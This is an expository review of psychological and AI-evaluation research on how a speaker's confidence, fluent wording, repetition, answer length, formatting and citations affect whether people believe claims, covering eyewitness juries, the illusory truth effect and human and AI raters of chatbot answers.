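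After a man raped Jennifer Thompson, she looked at police photographs for nearly five minutes before choosing Ronald Cotton with the words "I think this is the guy". The police later gave her feedback that confirmed her choice, and at the trial in 1985 she identified him confidently. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident when she first picked him out. Wixted and Wells blame the legal system for ignoring her initial doubt. They also cite Garrett's 2011 study of people cleared by DNA evidence, in which every mistaken eyewitness was highly confident at trial, though most had been unsure at the start.

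Feedback may be the largest cause of changes in a witness's confidence. In experiments, a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. It has less effect on accurate witnesses, so the gap in confidence between the two groups shrinks. Researchers ask witnesses how confident they were *at the time of the identification*, so the remark changes how they remember their own doubts. Witnesses who hear it also report having had a better view of the culprit. Most deny that the remark influenced them, but it affects them as much as it affects the witnesses who admit its influence.

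Witnesses also become more confident when they expect cross-examination and someone encourages them to prepare for it. Wixted and Wells think this happens because witnesses rehearse the event, which makes the memory more vivid and easier to retrieve, so it seems truer even if it is false. Wellborn quotes a law professor's warning that merely calming a nervous witness can "turn a skeptical witness into a true believer".

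Jurors seem to rely on the confidence a witness shows in court, which is less useful than the confidence stated at the identification. Nolo's *The Psychology of Eyewitness Identification* describes a 2020 study by Garrett and colleagues in which jurors gave the most weight to witnesses who were confident in court, regardless of how confident those witnesses had been at first. In the Kingston trials, the confidence witnesses had stated at the identification weeks earlier did not correlate significantly with the verdicts.

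### When it makes sense to trust a confident speaker

People often use a speaker's confidence as a shortcut for judging how much the speaker knows. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Thomas and McFadyen. They showed mathematically that the heuristic lets people exchange information efficiently when speakers sound about as sure as their knowledge warrants and speaker and listener want the same outcome.

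Two friends choosing a restaurant can meet both conditions. If one has heard good reports about the Thai place and the other knows nothing about either option, the second does well to follow the first's more confident suggestion. A used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years fails the second condition, because the dealer wants a sale whether or not the promise is true.

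The value of a confident tone depends on how much more often speakers sound sure when they are right than when they are wrong:

$$\text{odds of being right, given a sure tone} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{sounds sure} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{sounds sure} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Of the 100 imaginary witnesses, 86% of those who were right were sure at first, compared with 50% of those who were wrong, a ratio of about 1.7. By the trial, everyone was sure, so the ratio fell to 1 and confidence no longer helped show who was right.

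Pulford and colleagues tested whether knowledge makes people confident and whether that confidence then makes them persuasive. They paid pairs of students according to both partners' choices. In the first experiment, 56 students tried to match a facial composite, the kind police make from a witness's description, to one of nine photographs. In the main trials, one partner's composite was a good likeness and the other's didn't closely resemble any of the faces. The partners could talk but couldn't show each other their composites.

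The results supported the heuristic, and a second experiment with geometric shapes found a much larger effect. The effect was similar whether pairs talked face to face or by instant messaging, where they couldn't see expressions or hear tone of voice, so words alone seem to be enough to convey confidence. The researchers had expected pairs to do better face to face. Partners with strong evidence also typically suggested an answer first, which may itself have been persuasive.

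### What listeners do when a confident speaker is wrong

Other researchers have tested the effect of confidence separately from knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisors correctly predicted whether the price would rise for the same number of the 24 stocks. Two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. In the last of the three experiments, the advisor's confidence also affected how many correct predictions students thought the advisor had made.

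Confident speakers can lose credibility when listeners notice an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on this, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some uncertainty, and in half the versions the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony had no error, but less credible when it did.

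In the second experiment, 103 people judged a confident witness and an uncertain one who disagreed about a car accident. Participants favored the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, then favored the uncertain one. The error had nothing to do with the accident, so participants apparently took it as evidence of how reliable each witness's confidence was.

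MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by suggesting that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they have evidence about the speaker's calibration. Tenney calls this assumption the presumption of calibration in *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated speakers but children aged five and six did not, so the ability to use evidence about calibration may develop with age.

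The two sets of results may differ because noticing one obvious error is easier than comparing probabilities with outcomes for 24 stocks. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suspected something like this and ran two studies to test when people judge an advisor by calibration and when they rely on confidence instead.

In the first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. They could then revise each guess after receiving advice from a fictional advisor who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisors were about 95% sure and others about 30% sure. For the first five photographs, each advisor was either right every time or off by at least 20 pounds every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. Higher confidence made accurate advisors seem more credible (4.00 against 3.67 on a five-point scale)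 and inaccurate advisors seem less credible (2.23 against 2.84). How far participants moved toward the advice depended on the advisor's accuracy, but confidence had no significant effect.

The second study varied whether its 377 participants could find out how accurate the advisor was. Some learned this for free after each photograph, some never learned it, and others could pay to learn it. The table shows how far participants moved toward the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely.

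| Information about accuracy | Sure advisor | Unsure advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | .72 | .63 |
| None | .93 | .60 |
| For sale, all participants | .77 | .54 |
| For sale, participants who bought some | .67 | .68 |
| For sale, participants who bought none | .83 | .42 |

The difference in the first row isn't statistically significant. When participants had no information, they followed confident advisors much more than less confident ones, and whether the advice was right made no difference.

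The participants who could buy the information are the most relevant to anyone who judges answers under time pressure. They bought it only about 22% of the time it was available. Confidence also discouraged checking. Of the people with an unsure advisor, 53% bought information at least once, compared with 35% of those with a sure advisor. Not buying may have been sensible, because each purchase used up one lottery ticket and a perfect guess earned only two. But the people who didn't check still relied on confidence, which had no connection with accuracy in this experiment. Those who did check showed no such effect, although they may have been more careful to begin with, since they chose to check.

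### Does sounding surer always help?

Listeners don't always prefer the most confident speaker. In *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), expert witnesses with moderate confidence received the highest credibility ratings. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation leaves little uncertainty. Advisors whose confidence varied more also seemed more expert. This reaction is sensible, because when someone is equally sure about everything, their confidence doesn't help listeners tell which claims to doubt.

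People also seem to accept uncertainty when an advisor expresses it as a probability. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes a 2018 study by Gaertig and Simmons in which people received predictions about baseball games. They were more likely to prefer an advisor who gave uncertain advice, such as a team's percentage chance of winning. A probability can answer an uncertain question precisely, whereas "I'm not sure" may suggest that the advisor hasn't studied the question.

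Even so, speakers who profit from being believed have a reason to exaggerate. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, people selling advice were overconfident, which helped them sell it, and competition with other sellers made them more overconfident. Buyers took confidence as a sign of knowledge, but the sellers' interests made it a less reliable sign.

A speaker's confidence is most useful to a listener who knows how often the speaker has been right at each level of confidence. Suppose two advisors each say they are 90% sure, and the first has been right on 18 of 20 such occasions and the second on 12 of 20. The listener can accept the first advisor's 90% and treat the second's as closer to 60%. Even an overconfident speaker's confidence can be informative if the speaker is more confident when right than when wrong and the listener knows how much to discount it.

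Jurors rarely have a record of how often a witness is right when confident, because they usually hear the witness describe one event and never learn whether the account was accurate. The best substitute is evidence about how well witnesses' confidence matches their accuracy in general. This evidence is strongest for statements witnesses make at a properly run first lineup.

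## Does fluent wording make a claim seem truer?

A claim can also seem right because it is easy to take in, regardless of who makes it or how sure they sound. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several sources of fluency that don't depend on whether the claim is true, including the contrast between text and background, the legibility of a font or handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of the speaker's accent.

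The usual explanation is that taking in a message quickly produces a feeling of ease, which the reader treats as a sign that the claim is true or its author competent. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024), readers do this because people notice their feelings more readily than what caused them. Sometimes the feeling has a good cause, since coherent arguments are easier to follow, but it can also come from having read the claim the day before.

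### Repeated claims

Repetition is the best-tested way to make a statement easier to process. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first experiments, by Hasher and colleagues in 1977. People judged statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", then judged a mixture of old and new statements two and four weeks later. They rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true, a pattern called the illusory truth effect.

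Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal curve, a repeated statement would be rated higher than a new one about 60% of the time. An earlier meta-analysis of studies up to 2006 found a slightly larger effect, between 0.39 and 0.53 depending on the method. Most of the studies weren't preregistered, but those with a low risk of bias didn't give significantly different results.

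The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first see a statement. It was 0.47 when they only read the statement and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was. When they judged its truth the first time, the effect fell to 0.10, which isn't reliably different from zero. Neither limiting the time for the later judgment nor rewording the statement without changing its meaning made a clear difference.

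More repetition adds to the effect, but by less each time. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and the largest rise in perceived truth came with the second encounter. The effect also shrank over time in *The trajectory of truth*, where Henderson, Simons and Barr tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month, but it was still present at every test.

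### When people already know the answer

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, using statements that contradicted things their participants knew, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Researchers had long assumed that repetition only affects people who don't know the answer.

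They then compared two accounts of how people reach a verdict. Let $F$ be the probability that ease leads someone to answer "true", $K$ the probability that they retrieve the right answer from memory, and $G$ the probability that they guess "true" if neither happens. If ease comes first, the probability of accepting a false statement is

$$F + (1 - F)(1 - K)\,G$$

If knowledge comes first, it is

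$$(1 - K)\,[F + (1 - F)\,G]$$

Suppose someone knows the topic well, so that $K$ is 0.9, and guesses evenly, so that $G$ is 0.5. If repetition raises $F$ from 0.2 to 0.3, the result of the first formula rises from 24% to 33.5%, while that of the second rises only from 6% to 6.5%. The 2015 data fitted the first formula better.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that result. The paper revised the knowledge-first model to allow that people may recognize a truth more easily than they refute a falsehood. The two models then explained the existing data about equally well. In a new experiment with 198 people, repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, in plausible false ones by 0.25, and in absurd false ones by 0.17. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model fitted them badly.

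In a second experiment, 126 students read a hint before each statement. For example, before "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. The helpful hints made students much more accurate, but they didn't reduce the effect of repetition. So knowledge probably does take priority when people retrieve it, but repetition still has some effect on people who know the facts. That effect is small, since in both experiments people's judgments depended far more on whether a statement was true than on whether it was repeated.

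### Why relying on ease can make sense

Hassan and Barber explain the illusory truth effect as the result of people learning that fluent claims are often true outside the laboratory. One reason such claims are often true is that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose 100 people independently name the capital of Australia, and 55 say Canberra, 30 Sydney and 15 Melbourne. A visitor who overhears a few of them will probably hear "Canberra" most often, and would be sensible to believe the most familiar answer.

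Hearing a claim from several speakers is evidence for it only if the speakers are independent and are right more often than they agree on any one mistake. An advertiser who runs the same slogan fifty times is still one source, and so is a website whose error forty others copy. Rereading an answer makes it easier to read but adds no evidence. Familiarity also misleads people about popular misconceptions, such as the belief that vitamin C prevents colds.

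In most experiments, researchers repeat true and false statements equally often, so repetition doesn't indicate whether a statement is true, but participants still rate repeated statements as truer. Ye and colleagues found that the effect was about the same size whatever share of a study's statements were true. People can change this habit, though. In one experiment they cite, participants who had learned to associate ease of processing with falsehood rated easier statements as less true.

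### Legibility, accents and sentence structure

If ease itself makes claims seem true, making a claim easier by means other than repetition should also work. In the classic study, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in easy-to-read blue or red, and others in harder-to-read green, yellow or light blue. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the harder ones true at chance level. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the effect of repetition.

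Even that may be too high. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but didn't judge them truer. Switching unexpectedly from hard-to-read to easy-to-read text, which some researchers had thought would strengthen the effect, made no difference either. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had believed.

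Studies of wording have also had mixed results. *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments* (Schmidt and Heck, 2024) compared simple and complex versions of the same trivia statements. In the first two experiments, the complex versions took longer to read but seemed just as true, although repeating a statement made it seem truer, as usual. In a third experiment, with better-matched statements, the simple versions seemed slightly truer. Other researchers had reported that trivia seems truer in concrete wording than in abstract wording. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) repeated that experiment in person and online and found effects of about a tenth of a standard deviation, though the true effects could easily be zero.

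Research on accents has produced the most contradictory results. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, found that people judged statements such as "Ants don't sleep" less true when a non-native speaker read them out, and attributed this to the extra effort of understanding the speech. Three later studies with nearly the same method found no such difference. In 2021, Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari reported that British listeners doubted Polish-accented speakers, but less after some exposure to the accent. FORRT's replication catalog entry, *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust in What Nonnative Speakers Say*, lists one attempt to repeat this result, by Barlow and colleagues in 2024, which failed. However, Barlow's listeners understood the accented speech as well as the native speech, so the experiment couldn't show whether speech that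 is hard to understand is less believable.

These results don't fit the three-step explanation well, because in several experiments people read the easier text faster and still didn't believe it more. Repetition may work partly in another way. According to the referential theory, which Ye and colleagues discuss alongside fluency, people judge a statement by how well its parts fit together in memory. On this view, hearing "Osorno is in Chile" strengthens the link between Osorno and Chile, while showing the sentence in a clearer color wouldn't. The two explanations are compatible, since a stronger link also makes a statement easier to process.

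### Long words and judged intelligence

How easy a text is to read may also affect what readers think of its author. Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) describes five experiments on whether this works.

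In the first experiment, 71 students each read an extract from an application to graduate school and decided whether to admit the applicant. In some versions, Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the original extracts averaged 0.67 and the reworded ones −2.1. Clumsy substitutions could explain the difference, so later experiments used two published translations of Descartes and a sociology abstract whose long words Oppenheimer had replaced with short ones. The table shows readers' ratings of the author's intelligence, from 1 to 7.

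| Text | What made one version harder | Students | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes, named | More complex translation | 39 in both Descartes rows | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, anonymous | More complex translation | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract | Original long words | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Application essay | Awkward italic font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Application essay | Printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

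The last row shows the opposite effect. Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers could easily tell a failing printer had made the page hard to read, tried not to hold it against the author, and overcorrected.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's popularity suggests. Oppenheimer reports all the results as significant, but the test for the first experiment gives a p-value of about .09. The trend across that experiment's three levels of complexity does pass the usual .05 threshold. The p-value for the Descartes result is about .06, and the font result passes only on a one-sided test. The toner effect is over one standard deviation, but a sample of 27 students is too small to measure it precisely. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Oppenheimer also warns that Stanford students may be unusually able to see through difficult words, and that the experiments tested *needless*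 complexity, so a long word might help when it is the most precise one.

Complex language can even be a sign of quality. Oppenheimer cites earlier work in which students who used more long words got higher exam grades. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, which covers 299 preregistered replications, found that studies whose results held up tended to use more detailed, complex and confident language. Readers who distrust all difficult prose would ignore a cue with some validity.

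### Smooth lecturers

The experiments on lecturers come closer to a rater's situation because they use longer messages and measure what people learned from them. In 2013 Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short recorded lectures, in which the same instructor delivered the same content either smoothly or haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more, but both groups remembered about the same amount.

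Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors*, repeated the comparison with a 22-minute lecture. Students rated the instructor higher after the fluent version, and again their test scores didn't consistently differ. But this time the fluent version didn't make students more confident overall about what they had learned. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, did find that fluency increased confidence. The finding that students rate a fluent instructor more highly is therefore better supported than the finding that they overestimate what they learned.

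These lectures combine fluency with other cues. The fluent instructor in 2016 was "strong, confident, and deliberate" and the disfluent one "uncertain, hesitant, and disengaged", so students may have been responding to confidence or effort rather than ease. Still, Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016) recommends this kind of study over more work with contrived laboratory materials, and questions whether the effects of those materials will carry over to real learning. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students’ Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* reports the same pattern in an actual course, but this is a correlation, so the smoother instructors may also have taught better.

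### Ease, polish and vocabulary

"Well written" can mean that a text is easy to read, that its grammar is correct or that its vocabulary is sophisticated. "Utilization of the apparatus necessitates antecedent calibration" has correct grammar and sophisticated vocabulary but is hard to read. "You got to calibrate it before you use it" is easy to read, but its grammar is nonstandard.

Ease of reading has a small and unreliable effect on whether people believe a claim, unless the ease comes from repetition. Ease also depends on the reader, because jargon that slows a novice may be the quickest wording for an expert. Sophisticated vocabulary can make a writer seem capable but also makes the text harder to read, and in Oppenheimer's experiments the difficulty seems to have mattered more.

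None of these experiments varied grammatical correctness by itself. Correct grammar may well be a useful cue in human writing, since someone who checks spelling may also check dates. But language models rarely make grammatical errors whether their facts are right or wrong, so correct grammar barely helps a rater choose between two AI answers. It could still make both answers seem more carefully checked than they are.

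## Do raters of AI answers rely on the same cues?

Raters of AI answers mostly rely on the same cues. They tend to trust an answer more when it sounds sure and when it is long, even if it is no more likely to be right. The evidence on formatting and citations is more mixed, and there is little research on whether experts are less swayed by style than crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online).

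Researchers have three kinds of evidence about raters. Votes on leaderboards show what winning answers have in common, but a long answer may win because it contains more, so votes alone can't show that length swayed anyone. Experiments that change only an answer's style can show whether style sways raters, but not whether they then choose worse answers, since neat formatting may be worth having. To measure any harm to their choices, researchers need answers they already know to be right or wrong.

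### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early controlled test in which five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Some prompts included an instruction, hidden from the raters, to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use long technical words, or to write as if for a child.

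The researchers collected 1,500 answers this way. One group of crowd workers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The third group's ratings confirmed that the hidden instructions had changed the tone. Because a change of tone can also change how many mistakes an answer contains, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. For each kind of error, the table shows the percentage of answers in which the crowd workers found it and the percentage in which the researchers did. An inconsistency here means the answer misreports something in the prompt.

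| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Be assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Use simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Use complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The crowd workers marked the most factual errors in the cautious answers, where the authors found the fewest. They marked the fewest in the assertive answers, though the authors found a factual error in a quarter of those. If the authors were right, the workers missed at least nine in ten of the factual errors in the assertive answers and at least four in ten in the cautious ones. These figures are minimums because they assume that every error the workers marked was real. These workers had instructions to check facts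 on Wikipedia or Google.

Cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The cautious instruction also led models to refuse 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and the researchers left refusals out of the table.

Complex language had less effect. The crowd found about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the authors found somewhat fewer in the complex answers.

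The researchers' percentages rest on about 60 answers per row, so any of them could easily be off by ten points. The researchers also knew what they were testing, so independent experts would have been better judges. For each answer, they took the most common verdict among several crowd workers, so an error that only one worker caught usually didn't count. Some individual raters probably did better than the table suggests. The models date from 2023 and made more factual mistakes than current ones do, so the error rates are out of date, but raters may still react to an assertive tone in the same way.

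Across the answers, overall quality correlated with assertiveness at .68 and with complexity at .53. Different people rated quality and tone, so these correlations aren't just the result of one person giving similar marks on every scale. They still don't show whether sounding assertive raised the quality ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive. The hidden instructions provide stronger evidence. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher for quality than those written with no instruction, and answers written under the cautious instruction scored lowest.

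### Mismatched answers and the halo effect

Before changing the tone of any answers, Hosking and colleagues tested whether raters can judge one quality at a time. Crowd workers checked 900 answers, in pairs, for ten types of error. Some pairs included a "distractor", an answer the same model had written to a different prompt. A correct recipe is still correct when it appears under a request for a news summary, so distractors should have lost marks for relevance but not for accuracy.

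The raters were paying attention, because they scored the distractor below the other answer more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked it as less relevant, and they marked it as no more repetitive. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt. The instructions had told them to judge facts "regardless of what the request said".

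This looks like a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decide early that an answer is bad and then expect to find errors in it. Some raters may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong for this prompt". In either case, the accuracy scores may not measure only accuracy.

Overall scores also reflected factual errors only weakly. The researchers compared one group's quality scores with the errors another group marked. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. This may be partly because crowd workers miss many factual errors, so the errors they mark are a poor measure of an answer's accuracy. Raters who had checked for errors themselves gave quality scores that followed the errors more closely.

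Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) describe something similar in *Plausibility as Failure*, a mostly qualitative study. Their evaluators often confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But each round changed both the tasks and the rating forms, so the study can't separate their effects.

### "I am sure" and long explanations

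Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested separately the effects of how sure an answer sounded and how long it was. In the study, 301 people read AI answers to exam and trivia questions with known answers and estimated the chance that each AI answer was right. In the main experiment, an answer began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, so neither the phrase nor the length indicated whether the answer was right.

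People still relied on both. For all three models tested, their confidence in an answer rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This ability was measured by AUC, the chance that a person gives more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives .50. The average was .54 with long explanations and .57 with none, a difference small enough to be chance.

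When other participants read the models' explanations with no phrases added, their AUC was about .59 to .60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which participants didn't see, had AUCs of .75 to .78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it was apparent from the explanations.

A hedge can help people judge an AI's answer if it matches the probability the model gives that answer. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases in the main experiment where the phrase happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-probability answer. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments with exam questions, though, they didn't choose more right answers, probably because they didn't know a better answer when they doubted the AI's. Most lacked specialist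 knowledge, and they went along with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, and the AI's answer would have been right in 39% of those cases.

The participants who judged trivia answers were not allowed to look anything up, and all the models are now old. But *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggests that people still have trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Its participants rated chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. They gave correct answers an average of 3.77 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Like the jurors who watched eyewitnesses, they believed right and wrong accounts almost equally.

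### What votes show about length and citations

Leaderboards provide far more data than experiments, and their users choose their own questions. Search Arena, a site where visitors compare two AI models that can search the web, collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed these votes by adding a term for style, $\beta d$, to the difference in strength, $s_A - s_B$, in the Bradley–Terry formula. Here $d$ is how much longer answer A is than answer B, in standard deviations, and $\beta$ is how strongly length is associated with winning. They estimated $\beta$ at .334, which means that if two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer should win about 58% of the time. The estimate for the number of citations was .209, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55%.

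The link with length was less than half as strong for simple factual questions, at .156. That suggests voters consider more than length, since a short answer is often enough for such questions.

The findings on citations are more worrying. For about 800 conversations, an automated check compared each claim with the web page cited for it. Citations that supported the claim were associated with winning (coefficient .29), but irrelevant citations were too, almost as strongly (.27). Voters apparently rewarded the presence of citations and seldom opened them. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is purely correlational, and answers with many irrelevant citations could be better in other ways. Still, an irrelevant citation gives no support to its claim, so this is the clearest sign in the voting data that people judge answers by appearance.

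*SciArena* (2025) describes a similar site where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. Length was less strongly associated with votes there than on the general-purpose Chatbot Arena (coefficients of .141 and .25), and the coefficient for citations was only .039.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalyzed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons, which 102 researchers had judged, and found that citations had the opposite effect. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. These raters favored answers that drew on a wider variety of sources, by 1.8 points, and answers with more content that the other one lacked, by 4.2 points. Length had no significant effect.

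The two analyses probably disagree because Hou and colleagues held more things constant. Between two answers that cite an equally varied set of sources, the one with more citations may just repeat the same papers. Similarly, between two answers with the same amount of content, the extra length of the longer one may be mostly padding. So the votes that seem to favor long answers with many citations may partly favor answers that contain more. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, raters with doctoral-level training also marked down answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, a fault that anyone can see without opening a source.

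An older collection of ratings shows little sign of a length effect. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 169,000 pairs of answers. The preferred answers were longer by an average of only 16 characters, or about three words. Length could still have influenced raters, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. The dataset covers both helpfulness and safety, so raters could have preferred longer answers to ordinary questions and short refusals to dangerous ones. The two answers in a pair were also often about the same length, so raters had few chances to choose by length.

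Raters can also dislike an answer for being too long. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study preferred longer answers only until the answers became repetitive.

Researchers have warned that confidence may sway votes on AI leaderboards, but there is little measurement of the effect. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), who run the French government's AI comparison site, caution in *compar:IA* that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes, and that some visitors may not read both answers before choosing. They haven't estimated how often either happens. Confidence is also hard to separate from other cues, since people rate simply worded answers as less assertive. The cues can also be linked in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that penalizing length made a model more overconfident and less accurate.

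### Formatting, and how AI judges compare with people

Developers often replace human raters with an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare answers. AI judges don't seem to react to style exactly as people do, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) prepared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Two people, one of them the author, each judged 30 pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, 53% of the time.

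The human figure comes from 60 verdicts, so the true preference could plausibly be from about 45% to 70%. The two people chose the same version in only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. A third volunteer picked "Response 1" every time, and Soumik excluded those answers. The result is weak evidence about people in general, though the gap between these two people and the AI judges with the strongest preference is large.

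The gap, which Soumik treats as proof that the AI judges are biased, could partly reflect a real advantage in readability. Most of the judges favored markdown much more for mathematics, factual questions and code than for creative writing, where headings and lists are less useful.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a different result for formatting. For 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, the researchers wrote pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as length, jargon or structure, and compared people's choices with those of reward models and AI judges. Reward models were closest to people on structure, where their choices differed by about 15%. The gap was largest for jargon and vagueness, where it exceeded 50% because reward models chose jargon-heavy and vague answers much more often than people did. The two studies may not conflict, since Soumik tested AI judges and the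 15% figure is for reward models.

AI judges also differ in their preference for length. When Soumik had a model expand answers from an average of 64 words to 178, three of the five judges usually preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. All five usually recognized when an answer was longer because it was more complete. In Hou and colleagues' scientific comparisons, two of four AI judges strongly favored longer answers, but the human researchers didn't. All four also rewarded a variety of sources about three to four times as much as the researchers did, although they couldn't open any of the sources.

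People can be more biased than AI judges. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants and AI judges looked for fallacies in texts labeled as written by a human, an AI or both. The labels mainly influenced the people. A label identifies an answer's source rather than its style, but it can also distract from the content.

### Do experts do better than crowd workers?

Experience doesn't seem to help people spot lies. But expert raters of AI answers have a better chance of spotting errors, because they may know that a claim is false without relying on how it sounds.

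The most direct comparison is Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023). They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, some correct and others with deliberate mistakes, then edited the answers by hand where necessary. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Crowd workers, experts and AI judges compared the answers in pairs. The table gives some of the resulting scores on the Elo scale, which works like the Bradley–Terry model. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

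| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
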